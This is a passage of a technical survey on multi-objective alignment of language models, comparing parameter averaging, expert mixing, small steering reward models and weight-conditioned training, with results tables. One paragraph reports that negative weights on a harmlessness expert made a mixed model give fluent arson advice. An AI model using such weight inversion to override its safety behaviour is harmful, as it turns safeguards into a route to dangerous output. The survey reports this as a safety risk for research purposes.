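Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such reversals, since it takes small steps from a shared starting point. They are more likely when developers merge models with different origins. Tran and colleagues tested how far alignment can repair this mismatch. They re-initialized parts of a model several times, retrained those parts, and aligned the resulting versions before averaging them. When they re-initialized only the attention layers, the aligned versions were connected. When they re-initialized the whole model, the aligned versions were connected only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or three large text datasets. They acknowledge that a better alignment might exist, but for now averaging large models depends on a shared starting point.

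### Failures in experiments

Connectivity can fail even when the experts share a starting point. Shi and colleagues trained three Llama-2-7B experts with PPO and scored them on 2,000 prompts. They also averaged the experts' parameters with equal weights. The last row of the table averages the experts' scores, which gives the expected score of choosing one of the three at random.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
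|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness expert | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humour expert | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Equal average of parameters | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Random choice of expert | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The averaged model is worse than the lottery on harmlessness and humour, which contradicts connectivity. Setting λ = w can also be misleading. With equal reward weights, the humour expert alone has a mean score of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the equal average. These scores leave out the KL penalty, so part of the humour expert's lead may come from having moved further from the reference model.

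In another of their experiments, one expert dominated the average. They trained Mistral-7B experts for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity with DPO, and deliberately stopped early to see how imperfect experts would combine. The helpfulness expert beat the equal-weight average on helpfulness (66.7 against 65.9), complexity (40.8 against 39.5) and verbosity (44.4 against 41.9). The differences are small and the test used 200 prompts, but averaging is supposed to produce a model that no single expert beats on every reward.

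Rame and colleagues found that averaging did worse when the rewards were less alike. In image captioning, for BLEU4 and ROUGE, which are fairly similar, the averaged models scored well above models trained on weighted sums. METEOR, the metric on which averaging lost to direct training, is an outlier, and training on it lowered the scores on the other metrics.

Image generation followed the same pattern. Averaging outperformed direct training with two aesthetic rewards, but no longer did after the addition of a third reward for images that a detector considers safe. The detector flags poor images less often, so this reward conflicts with image quality. One proposed remedy is to train on all three rewards together first, then train one expert per reward from that improved starting point.

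The clearest evidence that averaging two experts can miss the Pareto front comes from captioning with BLEU1 and ROUGE, where averaging had seemed to match direct training. Rame and colleagues trained a third model on both rewards with equal weights. Averaging each expert with this joint model gave a better front than averaging the two experts with each other. They concede that this result shows a limit to the Pareto-optimality of averaged models.

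The two-parameter example shows why a joint model can help so much. The Pareto-optimal models lie on a curve from (0, 0) through (0.909, 0.091) to (1, 1), and a path with one bend follows this curve much better than a straight line does. The model halfway between expert 1 and the joint model has a loss of 0.23 on the first reward and 3.89 on the second. For the same loss on the first reward, averaging the two experts gives a loss of 8.07 on the second, and the lowest possible is 3.73.

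However, direct training on all the rewards is sometimes an easy standard to match. Rame and colleagues trained separate experts to locate small, medium and large objects in images. Both an equal average of the three experts' parameters and a model trained on all three rewards together did about as well as the model before training.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

Rame and colleagues argue that averaging is justified because the fine-tuned models share a starting point. Pre-training keeps the models close, and the quadratic approximation is reasonable over short distances. They regard a shared start as the main condition for connectivity, which they note fails for networks trained from scratch.

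The reply supports connectivity well, although the Llama-2 results above show that a shared start does not guarantee it. The reply gives less support for coverage. In the two-parameter example, halving the distance between the experts cuts the average's shortfall to a quarter, from 1.84 to 0.46, but it also cuts the reward gap between the experts to a quarter, from 11 to 2.75. The shortfall is still 16.7% of the gap. Averages of nearby experts are close to the front in absolute terms mainly because nearby experts offer less of a trade-off.

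The same caution applies to a more general guarantee by Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars, and average one expert in dangerous scenarios with another in realistic ones. Their theorem does not require quadratic rewards. It assumes that the curvature of each reward stays between a minimum m, greater than zero, and a maximum L in every direction. The best average then falls short of the optimum by at most

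C · ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖²

where C depends on m, L, the user's weights and the weights used to train the experts. The shortfall shrinks with the square of the distance, but so may the gap between the experts, as in the example.

The minimum curvature is also a strong assumption for a transformer. Work by Tran and colleagues implies that rescaling Q slightly and K by the inverse factor leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the reward has zero curvature in that direction. The theorem could still fairly describe the directions in which fine-tuning moves a model, but as it stands it does not apply to the full set of parameters.

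Nie and colleagues trained each expert on a mixture of both rewards, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, instead of on a single reward. In a simplified quadratic case, they show that averages of such experts are exactly optimal for any w between those two mixtures. In their driving simulator, averaging parameters gave a better front than mixing the experts' predictions. The rewards along the path between the experts lay above the straight line, as connectivity requires. But extrapolating beyond the experts produced models with higher rewards and lower penalties than the averages, which is further evidence that connectivity can hold without coverage.

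Developers can also train for coverage instead of hoping that it emerges. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2023), in *Pareto Manifold Learning*, conjecture that some set of networks exists whose averages trace the whole front, and they train the networks together to find it. At each step, their algorithm:

1. draws random coefficients and averages the networks with them;
2. calculates the average's loss on each task and adds up the losses, using the same coefficients as weights;
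3. updates all the networks to reduce this sum.

An extra loss term penalizes averages that get worse at a task as that task's coefficient rises. Training uses the same numbers for λ and w, so the networks learn parameters for which λ = w is a good choice. On image classification, tabular data and scene understanding, the method did better than earlier methods that produce a range of trade-offs. These were supervised tasks, so it is unclear how well it would work for language models and learned rewards. It also lacks the main convenience of a soup, which is that different teams can train the experts separately and add a new one later.

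The conjecture is false in the two-parameter example because no straight line can follow a curved set of Pareto-optimal models. Joint training could still find a line that stays closer to the curve than the line between the two separate experts does.

### What developers can check

Before averaging, developers should confirm that the experts come from the same checkpoint and that no later processing has rearranged their parameters. Averaging the adapters' products BA also protects against sign reversals, because reversing the signs of both B and A leaves their product unchanged.

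Next, they can score the experts and a few averages on validation prompts, which requires no training. If an average scores below the line between the experts on some reward, connectivity has failed for that pair. If the rewards are close to quadratic, the midpoint should lose only about a quarter of the gap between the experts on each reward, while a lottery would lose half. A much larger loss suggests that the experts are too far apart for the quadratic analysis to apply. Another warning sign is an expert that scores below the starting model on the other rewards, as the METEOR expert did.

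Developers can also use the same scores to calculate Δ₁ and Δ₂, which give a first guess at λ for each w. They should then try nearby values of λ and keep the one that does best on the validation prompts.

None of these scores can show that the averages cover the Pareto front. If both rewards in the two-parameter example had a curvature of 5.5 in both parameters, the experts and all their averages would get the same scores as before, including 2.75 at the midpoint, but every average would be Pareto-optimal. To distinguish the two cases, developers have to test a model that is off the line between the experts. The simplest way is to train one more model on an equally weighted sum of the rewards. If it dominates the nearest average, that average is not Pareto-optimal, and developers can include the new model as a third model in the averaging. Two runs with identical settings can differ by a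 few percent, so if the joint model wins narrowly, its training should be repeated with another random seed.

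## Better experts and mixed predictions

When averages of single-reward experts fall short of the Pareto front, developers can change either the experts or the way they combine them. Several methods still add up the experts' parameters but train the experts differently, or allow mixing coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1. Multi-objective decoding mixes the experts' predictions instead of their parameters.

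### Experts trained on skewed mixtures of rewards

A line through two models near the middle of a curved front should stay closer to the front than a line between single-reward experts. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains each expert on a weighted sum of all the rewards, in which one dominant reward gets a weight b and the others share the rest equally. With two rewards and b = 0.7, the experts train with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7).

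Setting λ equal to w would now be a mistake. A user with weights (0.7, 0.3) should get the first expert unchanged, which takes coefficients of (1, 0). The method, Bone Soup, instead looks for coefficients that turn the experts' training weights into w:

0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = w₁

0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = w₂

For w = (0.9, 0.1), the solution is λ = (1.5, −0.5). Because the second coefficient is negative, the merged model extrapolates past the first expert, away from the second. Both coefficients stay between 0 and 1 only if w₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7. For any number of rewards, λ = B⁻¹w, where each column of the matrix B holds the reward weights used to train one expert.

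The rule is exact if the best parameters move along a straight line at a constant rate as w changes. They do not move this way in the two-parameter example from the previous section, where the rewards have different curvatures. The table gives weighted losses for that example.

| Reward weights | Averaged single-reward experts, λ = w | Bone Soup, b = 0.7 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.75 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
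| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

Bone Soup is almost optimal in the middle of the front, but a user who cares about only one reward would be better off with that reward's own expert.

In practice, single-reward experts are imperfect, so training experts on a mixture of rewards may not worsen the ends of the front. When Xie and colleagues trained a question-answering model on factuality alone, it quickly drifted from the reference model and reached the limit at which training stops. Experts trained on a mixture were more stable and ended up more factual, even though factuality counted for less in their reward. Xie and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models partly corrects the errors of each.

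They choose b by training with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual number of steps and keeping the value that gives the largest hypervolume. On question answering they chose 0.6, which makes the method rely heavily on extrapolation. A user with weights (1, 0) then needs coefficients of 3 and −2 on the two experts, and only three of eleven evenly spaced weightings avoid extrapolation.

The assistant and summarization experiments used Llama-2 7B, and the question-answering experiments used the smaller T5-large. The table gives hypervolumes.

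| Trade-off | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant: helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Assistant: helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Summaries: faithfulness and preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Answers: factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Answers: completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Answers: factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Multi-objective decoding scored about the same as the soup on the first three trade-offs (1.08, 1.09 and 0.62). On summaries, Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume (1.23) than Bone Soup, but only six of its points lay on its front.

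Some of Bone Soup's lead may come from a final step that moves the merged model 10% to 50% further from the starting model. This step improved Bone Soup's front for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it might improve an ordinary soup too.

The rule for λ also matters. With the same experts but λ equal to w, the merged models did worse than the ordinary soup on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better on the other two question-answering trade-offs. The exact training mixture seems less important. Xie and colleagues tried eight other random matrices, and all of them beat the ordinary soup on all three trade-offs.

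### Training on pairs where the rewards agree

In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute poor averages to preference pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is more harmless. They remove these pairs before training.

For each pair, reward models score both responses on every criterion. After putting the scores on a common scale, the program subtracts the rejected response's scores from the preferred response's to get the gaps g₁ to g_N. The consistency of the pair is

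(g₁ + … + g_N) / (√N · √(g₁² + … + g_N²))

Consistency is the cosine of the angle between the list of gaps and a list of ones. Gaps of (1, 1) give a consistency of 1, gaps of (1, 0) give 0.71, and gaps of (1, −2) give −0.32. With two criteria, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only the pairs in which the preferred response is at least as good on both. Xu and colleagues then train one DPO expert per criterion on the remaining pairs, average the experts' parameters with many coefficients, and keep the averages that no other average dominates on validation prompts.

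Llama-2 7B was trained with adapters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The table gives the rewards on 200 test prompts. The threshold for the filtered data was 0.7.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Helpfulness expert, all data | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| Harmlessness expert, all data | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of these experts | 1.62 | −0.01 |
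| Helpfulness expert, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmlessness expert, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Average of these experts (VC-Soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement comes from filtering. Before any merging, the filtered helpfulness expert dominates the average of the two unfiltered experts. Merging adds 0.10 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness.

Xu and colleagues think that filtering works by preventing the experts' parameters from interfering with each other. They found that the filtered experts lay closer together in every layer and had changed in more similar directions. But the unfiltered experts also merged well. Their average scored 1.62 on helpfulness and −0.01 on harmlessness, while a lottery between them with the same helpfulness would score about −1.87 on harmlessness. As with BeaverTails, the gain from filtering may instead come from pairs that teach an expert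 to improve on both criteria.

However, filtering narrows the range of policies to choose from. The unfiltered experts differ by 3.99 on helpfulness and 3.67 on harmlessness, while the filtered ones differ by only 0.85 and 0.59. Someone who wants the most harmless model would still prefer the unfiltered expert. Xu and colleagues also observed that stricter thresholds raised the front but shortened it.

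In a test with honesty as a third criterion, VC-Soup had the highest average reward, 2.39, compared with 1.42 for DPO loss weighting, 0.96 for MODPO and 0.19 for an ordinary soup. Honesty scores dominate these averages because they ranged from −14.4 to 4.4, much more widely than scores on the other two criteria. Loss weighting scored higher than VC-Soup on harmlessness (0.46 against 0.11).

### Training in the linear regime

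*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* makes averaging parameters equivalent to averaging outputs by replacing the model with its first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ₀) + J(x)·Δ

Here J(x) measures how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. Training keeps θ₀ and J fixed and adjusts only Δ, using the DPO loss. Each criterion has its own Δ, and a developer can add the two Δs with any coefficients.

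The experiments aimed to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers more helpful and less wordy, using 6,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 6,000 for verbosity. When the coefficients added up to one, the linearized models hardly became less wordy, with verbosity rewards between 55 and 60. The experiments kept the helpfulness coefficient at 1 and raised the verbosity coefficient to as high as 5 to get lower verbosity rewards.

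| Coefficient on the verbosity expert | Ordinary DPO: helpfulness / verbosity | Linearized DPO: helpfulness / verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 / 50.1 | 56.6 / 59.7 |
| 2 | 39.2 / 24.4 | 55.8 / 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 37.1 |
| 4.5 | 32.9 / 10.0 | 46.6 / 24.3 |

At a verbosity of about 24, the linearized model had a helpfulness of 46.6, compared with 39.2 for the ordinary model. The linearized model also changed more gradually as the coefficient increased, while the ordinary model lost 11 points of helpfulness between coefficients of 1.5 and 2. But the linearized model's verbosity never fell below 20.6, so it missed the least verbose part of the front.

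These results are preliminary, as they come from 100 prompts and a small model, and the published scores are not fully consistent. The ordinary helpfulness expert on its own scores 31.5 on helpfulness in one series of tests and about 51 in two others. Linearization also requires an extra calculation every time the model processes text, and it increased training time from 2.5 to 3.5 hours per criterion on the same hardware.

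### Adding more than an average

Averaging shrinks every expert's change. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, first averages DPO experts and then adds further multiples of what each one learned. With Δ_i for the difference between expert i and the reference model, the result is

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N + φ₁Δ₁ + … + φ_NΔ_N

Because the λ's sum to one, this is the same as starting from the reference model and adding (λ_i + φ_i)Δ_i for each expert. The combined coefficients λ_i + φ_i don't have to sum to one. For example, λ = (0.5, 0.5) and φ = (0.5, 0.5) add both changes in full.

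Liu trained helpfulness and harmlessness experts from four starting models on BeaverTails, then searched for good coefficients on a development set of 1,000 prompts. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The first number is helpfulness (higher is better) and the second is harm (lower is better). The middle column shows the results of a single DPO run on pairs in which the preferred response was both more helpful and less harmful.

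| Starting model | Averaged experts | DPO on agreeing pairs | PEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 3.0 / −11.2 | 3.9 / −11.4 | 13.1 / −12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.8 / −11.0 | 3.2 / −11.1 | 12.1 / −12.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.8 / −10.0 | 7.8 / −9.9 | 11.7 / −12.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 / −10.8 | 7.1 / −10.8 | 8.7 / −11.2 |

Across five test sets and four models, PEO was more helpful than the averaged experts in all 20 comparisons and less harmful in 18. In one example, a user asks for the home address of a company's founder. The helpfulness expert gives an address and the harmlessness expert refuses. PEO declines to give the home address but offers the location of the company's headquarters.

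The gains are large enough to call for caution. With Llama 1, the helpfulness expert scored only 3.9, less than a third of PEO's score. This suggests that the experts had not moved far from the reference model, so longer training or a weaker KL penalty might have achieved much of the same gain. Liu did not compare PEO with either. The search for coefficients also seems to have been guided by the same models that scored the answers, and a model far from its reference can more easily exploit their flaws. The weak results for DPO on agreeing pairs are also hard to reconcile with VC-Soup, where selecting such pairs brought most of the improvement.

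### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Multi-objective decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, combines the experts as they write. It follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If expert i is optimal for reward i, its probability for a response y is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_i(x,y) / β)

Suppose that all the experts share the same reference model and the same β. Raising each expert's probability to the power w_i and multiplying the results gives

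π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_N(y|x)^w_N ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(w₁ + … + w_N) · exp(w·r(x,y) / β)

The weights sum to one, so the reference model's exponent is 1, and the right-hand side is the formula for π_w. Multiplying the experts' probabilities therefore gives exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum would ideally produce. The mixing coefficients equal w, so no search is needed. The reward models aren't needed either, because the experts' probabilities already contain the information required.

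The rule is exact when applied to the probabilities of whole responses, but there are too many possible responses to score, so Shi and colleagues apply it one token at a time. At each step, the experts assign probabilities to every possible next token, and the program combines these using the same powers and picks the token with the highest result.

For example, suppose an answer about medication can begin with "Take", "Ask" or "Sorry". "Ask" and "Sorry" each lead to one answer, while "Take" leads to either an exact dose or a general warning. After "Take", the helpfulness expert gives the dose 90% of the time and the harmlessness expert 10%. The reward weights are (0.8, 0.2).

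| First token | Helpfulness expert | Harmlessness expert | Mixed token by token | Mixed over whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 70% | 5% | 54% | 46% |
| Ask | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Sorry | 5% | 60% | 11% | 13% |

For "Take", the token-by-token calculation is 0.70^0.8 × 0.05^0.2 = 0.413. The other two tokens get 0.267 and 0.082. Dividing each of the three values by their sum gives the percentages in the fourth column.

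The last column differs because the experts disagree about what should follow "Take". When the program multiplies their probabilities for the dose and the warning, the two products add up to only 0.735. The correct value for "Take" is therefore 0.413 × 0.735 = 0.304. Mixing token by token omits this reduction because it chooses the first token without considering later ones, then rescales the next probabilities to add up to one. In general, it is too likely to choose tokens after which the experts disagree.

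Always picking the top token can also miss the best response. In the example, it picks "Take" and then the dose, a response that scores 0.239, while the response that starts with "Ask" scores 0.267. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may reduce quality.

Real experts are not optimal. Shi and colleagues prove that if each expert's log-probability for every response is within L of the optimal expert's, the mixture over whole responses falls short of the best value by at most 2·exp(C)·L, where C is a bound on how far the experts are from the reference model. The guarantee is weak for long responses because L bounds the error over the whole response. An error of 0.05 per token adds up to 5 over 100 tokens if the errors all have the same sign.

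### What mixing predictions gained and cost

In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, it achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the experts' parameters. The percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If the increase is relative to the mean score of 0.39 reported earlier for averaged parameters, mixed predictions would score about 0.44, still well below the humour expert alone.

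Mixing predictions beat averaging parameters on every pair of rewards. Separate training with multi-objective RLHF was still better than mixing predictions at balancing harmlessness and humour, but mixing generally had the better front on summaries. In an experiment with DPO experts for safety, mixing did slightly worse than MODPO.

The experts only need to share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so developers can combine models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone. It also raised the score on mathematics problems from 33 to 44 and cut a measure of toxicity from 5 to 0.58. With roughly equal weights, the coding score fell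 to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone. The coding model's training did not use the KL-penalized objective, so the derivation does not strictly cover this case.

The rule also allows negative weights, which creates a safety problem. Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness expert weights from 0 down to −4 and raised the other expert's weight to match. The harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model gave fluent advice on arson. Averaging parameters with the same coefficients produced only a repeated word. Anyone who can set the weights freely can therefore use a safety expert to produce unsafe answers, so a provider would need to restrict the weights.

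The main drawback is that every expert has to run for every token, so three experts take about three times as much computation as a soup. Storing the experts as adapters on one shared model saves memory, but each expert still has to process the text.

### Small reward models that steer a frozen model

Newer methods reduce this cost by leaving the large model unchanged and steering it with smaller ones. An ordinary reward model scores complete responses, which is little help in choosing the next token. GenARM, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses an autoregressive reward model instead. This is a language model that developers train on comparisons so that the log-probability it gives a response serves as the reward. It scores every possible next token in a single step. With one such model π_i per criterion, the probability of the next token is proportional to

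π_base · π₁^(w₁/β) · … · π_N^(w_N/β)

where π_base is the large model. This is again a product of predictions made token by token, so it is an approximation for the same reason as multi-objective decoding.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the N reward models with one that takes w as an input. Joint training lets this model learn how the criteria trade off, whereas separately trained reward models may conflict when combined. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model steers a 65-billion-parameter language model. The table shows what each method would need for three criteria at those sizes.

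| Method | Models to train | Parameters in use at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | three of 65 billion | 65 billion |
| Multi-objective decoding | three of 65 billion | 195 billion |
| GenARM | three of 7 billion | 86 billion |
| PARM | one of 7 billion | 72 billion |

The soup is still the cheapest to run, but somebody has to fine-tune the large model three times first.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single reward model but changes how w enters it. PARM has separate components for what the criteria share and for what is specific to each, and the two can become entangled. UniARM computes one shared set of features, then scales and shifts them according to w. On a safety task, this raised the hypervolume by 18.5% and the mean inner product (the average weighted sum of rewards, using each user's own weights) by 30.2%. When a small reward model steered a larger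 language model, the gains were 9.1% and 6.8%. UniARM adds no parameters or delay compared with PARM.

It is less clear whether these methods match the quality of earlier ones. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the methods, using Alpaca-7B as the language model. Multi-objective decoding had a hypervolume of 114, GenARM 111 and PARM 103, the reverse of the ranking the newer methods' designers would expect. However, the paper describes multi-objective decoding as combining models "in parameter space", so the figure of 114 may belong to a different method.

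Their own method, CAGE, had a hypervolume of 261. It treats each criterion as a player in a game. For every token, each player chooses how strongly to push for the candidates it favours, up to a limit set by its reward and its weight, and incurs a penalty for the push. An algorithm adjusts the players' choices repeatedly until they stop changing. With PARM's type of single reward model, the same procedure reached 177, so both the game and the separate reward models seem to help. With three criteria and a different language model, CAGE barely improved on GenARM (7.26 against 7.17). CAGE needs no training beyond the reward models, but it has to solve an optimization problem over 50 candidate tokens at every step, which offsets some of the computation saved by steering with small models.

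## One model that reads the weights in its prompt

The simplest way to give a conditioned policy its reward weights is to write them in the prompt. Lee and colleagues begin each request with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, one of these models lists game animals if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights it also advises checking local laws and getting a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refuses. The parameters are the same in all three cases, so a provider stores and runs a single model.

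A model that hasn't been trained to follow reward weights in its prompt still responds to them a little, but it hasn't learned how "20% helpful" relates to a particular reward model's scores. Early methods taught this relationship by imitation, while later ones use the weights directly in training.

### Asking for target scores

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on labelled responses. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, one model learns to predict attributes of a response and labels a large dataset with them. A second model learns to reproduce each response from its prompt and labels. A user can then request, for example, a helpfulness of 4 and a humour of 1.

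*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that this training doesn't check whether a response to such a request would earn those labels. SteerLM 2.0 therefore samples several responses per request and trains the model towards those that best match the requested attributes. Imitation can also move a model far from its starting point. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of SteerLM had a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text. The original format is still used as a baseline, for example in *Steerable by Design* (2026).

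Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used reward models to provide the labels:

1. Score every response in a dataset, rescale each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write the scores after the prompt.
2. Train the model to reproduce the response by minimizing −log π(y | x, r₁, …, r_N), where r₁ to r_N are the scores.
3. Generate new responses with the target at its maximum for every reward but one and at a random value for the last. Score them, discard any that fall below a threshold on all the rewards, and continue training on the rest, together with original examples that pass the same filter.

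Poor responses are useful in the second step because the model learns from them what low-scoring responses look like. The third step is necessary because few of the original examples lie near the front.

Users have weights rather than target scores, so the developer needs a rule for translating one into the other. If every reward runs from 0 to 1, Yang and colleagues choose the targets z that maximize w₁z₁ + … + w_N z_N subject to

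(z₁^p + … + z_N^p)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The number p sets the assumed shape of the front. With two rewards, p = 2 makes the front a quarter circle, and an infinite p makes it the corner of a square, where both rewards can reach their maximum together. With an infinite p, the maximization would give the same targets for all weights, so the rule was adjusted by hand. A reward whose weight is at least 1/N gets the maximum as its target, and any other reward gets N·w_i.

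| Rule | Targets for weights (0.5, 0.5) | Targets for weights (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Target equals weight | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| p = 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.97, 0.24) |
| p = ∞, adjusted | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.40) |

The first rule puts the targets on a straight line, so they are lower than the model could reach if the front bulges outwards. The last rule usually sets targets that the model can't reach, so the result depends on how it extrapolates. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of p made little difference and used the last rule. Training took about a tenth of the GPU time of multi-objective RLHF.

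Later experiments suggest that imitation limits the method. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), its front spread out early but hardly improved with more training. The front also shrank badly when Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models not used in training.

### Ranking two responses by weighted reward

A model that takes weights instead of target scores needs no estimate of what is attainable. Gupta and colleagues trained one with MO-ODPO, which applies DPO to responses that the policy generates during training. For every prompt x, the program repeats these steps:

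1. Draw random weights w, round them to one decimal place and write them before the prompt.
2. Generate two responses with the current policy.
3. Score both on every reward, without showing the reward models the weights, and compute each response's weighted sum.
4. Call the response with the higher sum y⁺ and the other y⁻, and update the policy to reduce

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x,w) / π_ref(y⁺|x,w)) − β log(π(y⁻|x,w) / π_ref(y⁻|x,w)) )

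This is the ordinary DPO loss with w added to the prompt. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.8. With weights (0.8, 0.2) the first wins by 0.78 to 0.56, and with (0.2, 0.8) the second wins by 0.74 to 0.42. The policy can prefer the right response in both cases only by using the weights in the prompt. If one response is better on both rewards, it wins under any weights, so the pair doesn't train the policy to use them.

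The loss depends only on which of the two sums is higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. And because y⁺ is always the response with the higher sum, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the policy favours y⁺ more strongly. So unlike MODPO, MO-ODPO doesn't train the policy towards exactly π_w, the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's assistant data and on Reddit summaries. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Averaging the parameters of expert models trained with online DPO gave higher scores at the ends of the front but worse trade-offs in between. In one example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advises against it and lists the risks,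 while the reinforcement learning version suggests making up skills and qualifications.

### When the model ignores the weights

The weights in the first step come from a Dirichlet distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one parameter α_i for each reward. Parameters of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, while (0.5, 0.5) favours the extremes and (5, 5) favours roughly even splits.

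This choice affects how much a policy gains by reading the weights. In the medication example, a full answer earns (1, 0) and a refusal earns (0, 1). A policy that reads the weights and gives the better of the two responses earns the larger weight, while one that ignores them averages 0.5 whatever it does, as long as the distribution gives both rewards the same average weight.

| Dirichlet parameters | Average when the policy reads the weights | Gain over ignoring them |
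|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (5, 5) | 0.62 | 0.12 |

If most of the sampled weights are near the middle, the gain is small, and the policy may learn one style for everyone. If most are near the extremes, it may learn two styles and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues observed both failures. With low parameters on the assistant data, the policy could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. With high parameters on summaries, its responses clustered around one point of the front. They got their best results with parameters of 1.0 for the assistant and 0.7 for summaries.

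The starting model seems to matter too. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO with adapters on Llama-2 7B, the front stayed collapsed even after extra passes through the data. They suggest that the method can spread a front only if the starting model already produces responses that differ on both rewards, since otherwise changing w rarely changes which response wins. But in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) also used adapters and found that MO-ODPO was the strongest of their baselines on Alpaca-7B and Qwen3-8B. They trained their own method with an initial supervised stage, which for Alpaca mainly got the model used to prompts that contain weights. If the baseline had the same start, that may explain the difference.

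### Tying the rewards to the request

One way to stop a model from ignoring the weights is to penalize it when its rewards don't match them. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, do this with a method called MOC (multi-objective control). For each w, it maximizes

c₁ · (w₁J₁ + … + w_N J_N) − c₂ · max(0, D − φ)

Here J_i is the usual reinforcement learning objective for reward i, and D is the mean squared difference between the list of expected rewards and the list of weights. The penalty applies only when D exceeds a tolerance φ, which is 0.1 in the language experiments. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to one. At each step, the program chooses them to make the combined gradient as short as possible. In theory, a small step along that gradient improves both terms unless the gradient is zero. The program avoids calculating extra gradients by estimating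 c₁ and c₂ from quantities that PPO has already computed.

Comparing rewards with weights requires a common scale. MOC rescales each reward so that an average response scores 1 and a response two standard deviations below average scores 0. Consider a policy with average rewards, (1, 1), and a user with weights (0.8, 0.2). D is 0.34, so the penalty applies, and it pulls the second reward down four times as hard as the first. If the two rewards' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5. The combined step then gives the first reward a weight of

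0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.3

and the second a weight of

0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.3

Training therefore lowers the second reward, even though the user gave it a fifth of the weight. This spreads the trade-offs apart, but a negative weight can lead away from the Pareto front. He and colleagues say the goal is to meet each user's expectations rather than just maximize rewards.

They removed each term in turn while training Qwen2.5-7B. Kendall's tau measures how closely the trade-offs in the outputs follow the order of the requested weights. It is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 when there is no relation.

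| Training objective | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 10.9 | 0.96 |
| Weighted reward only | 6.3 | 0.56 |
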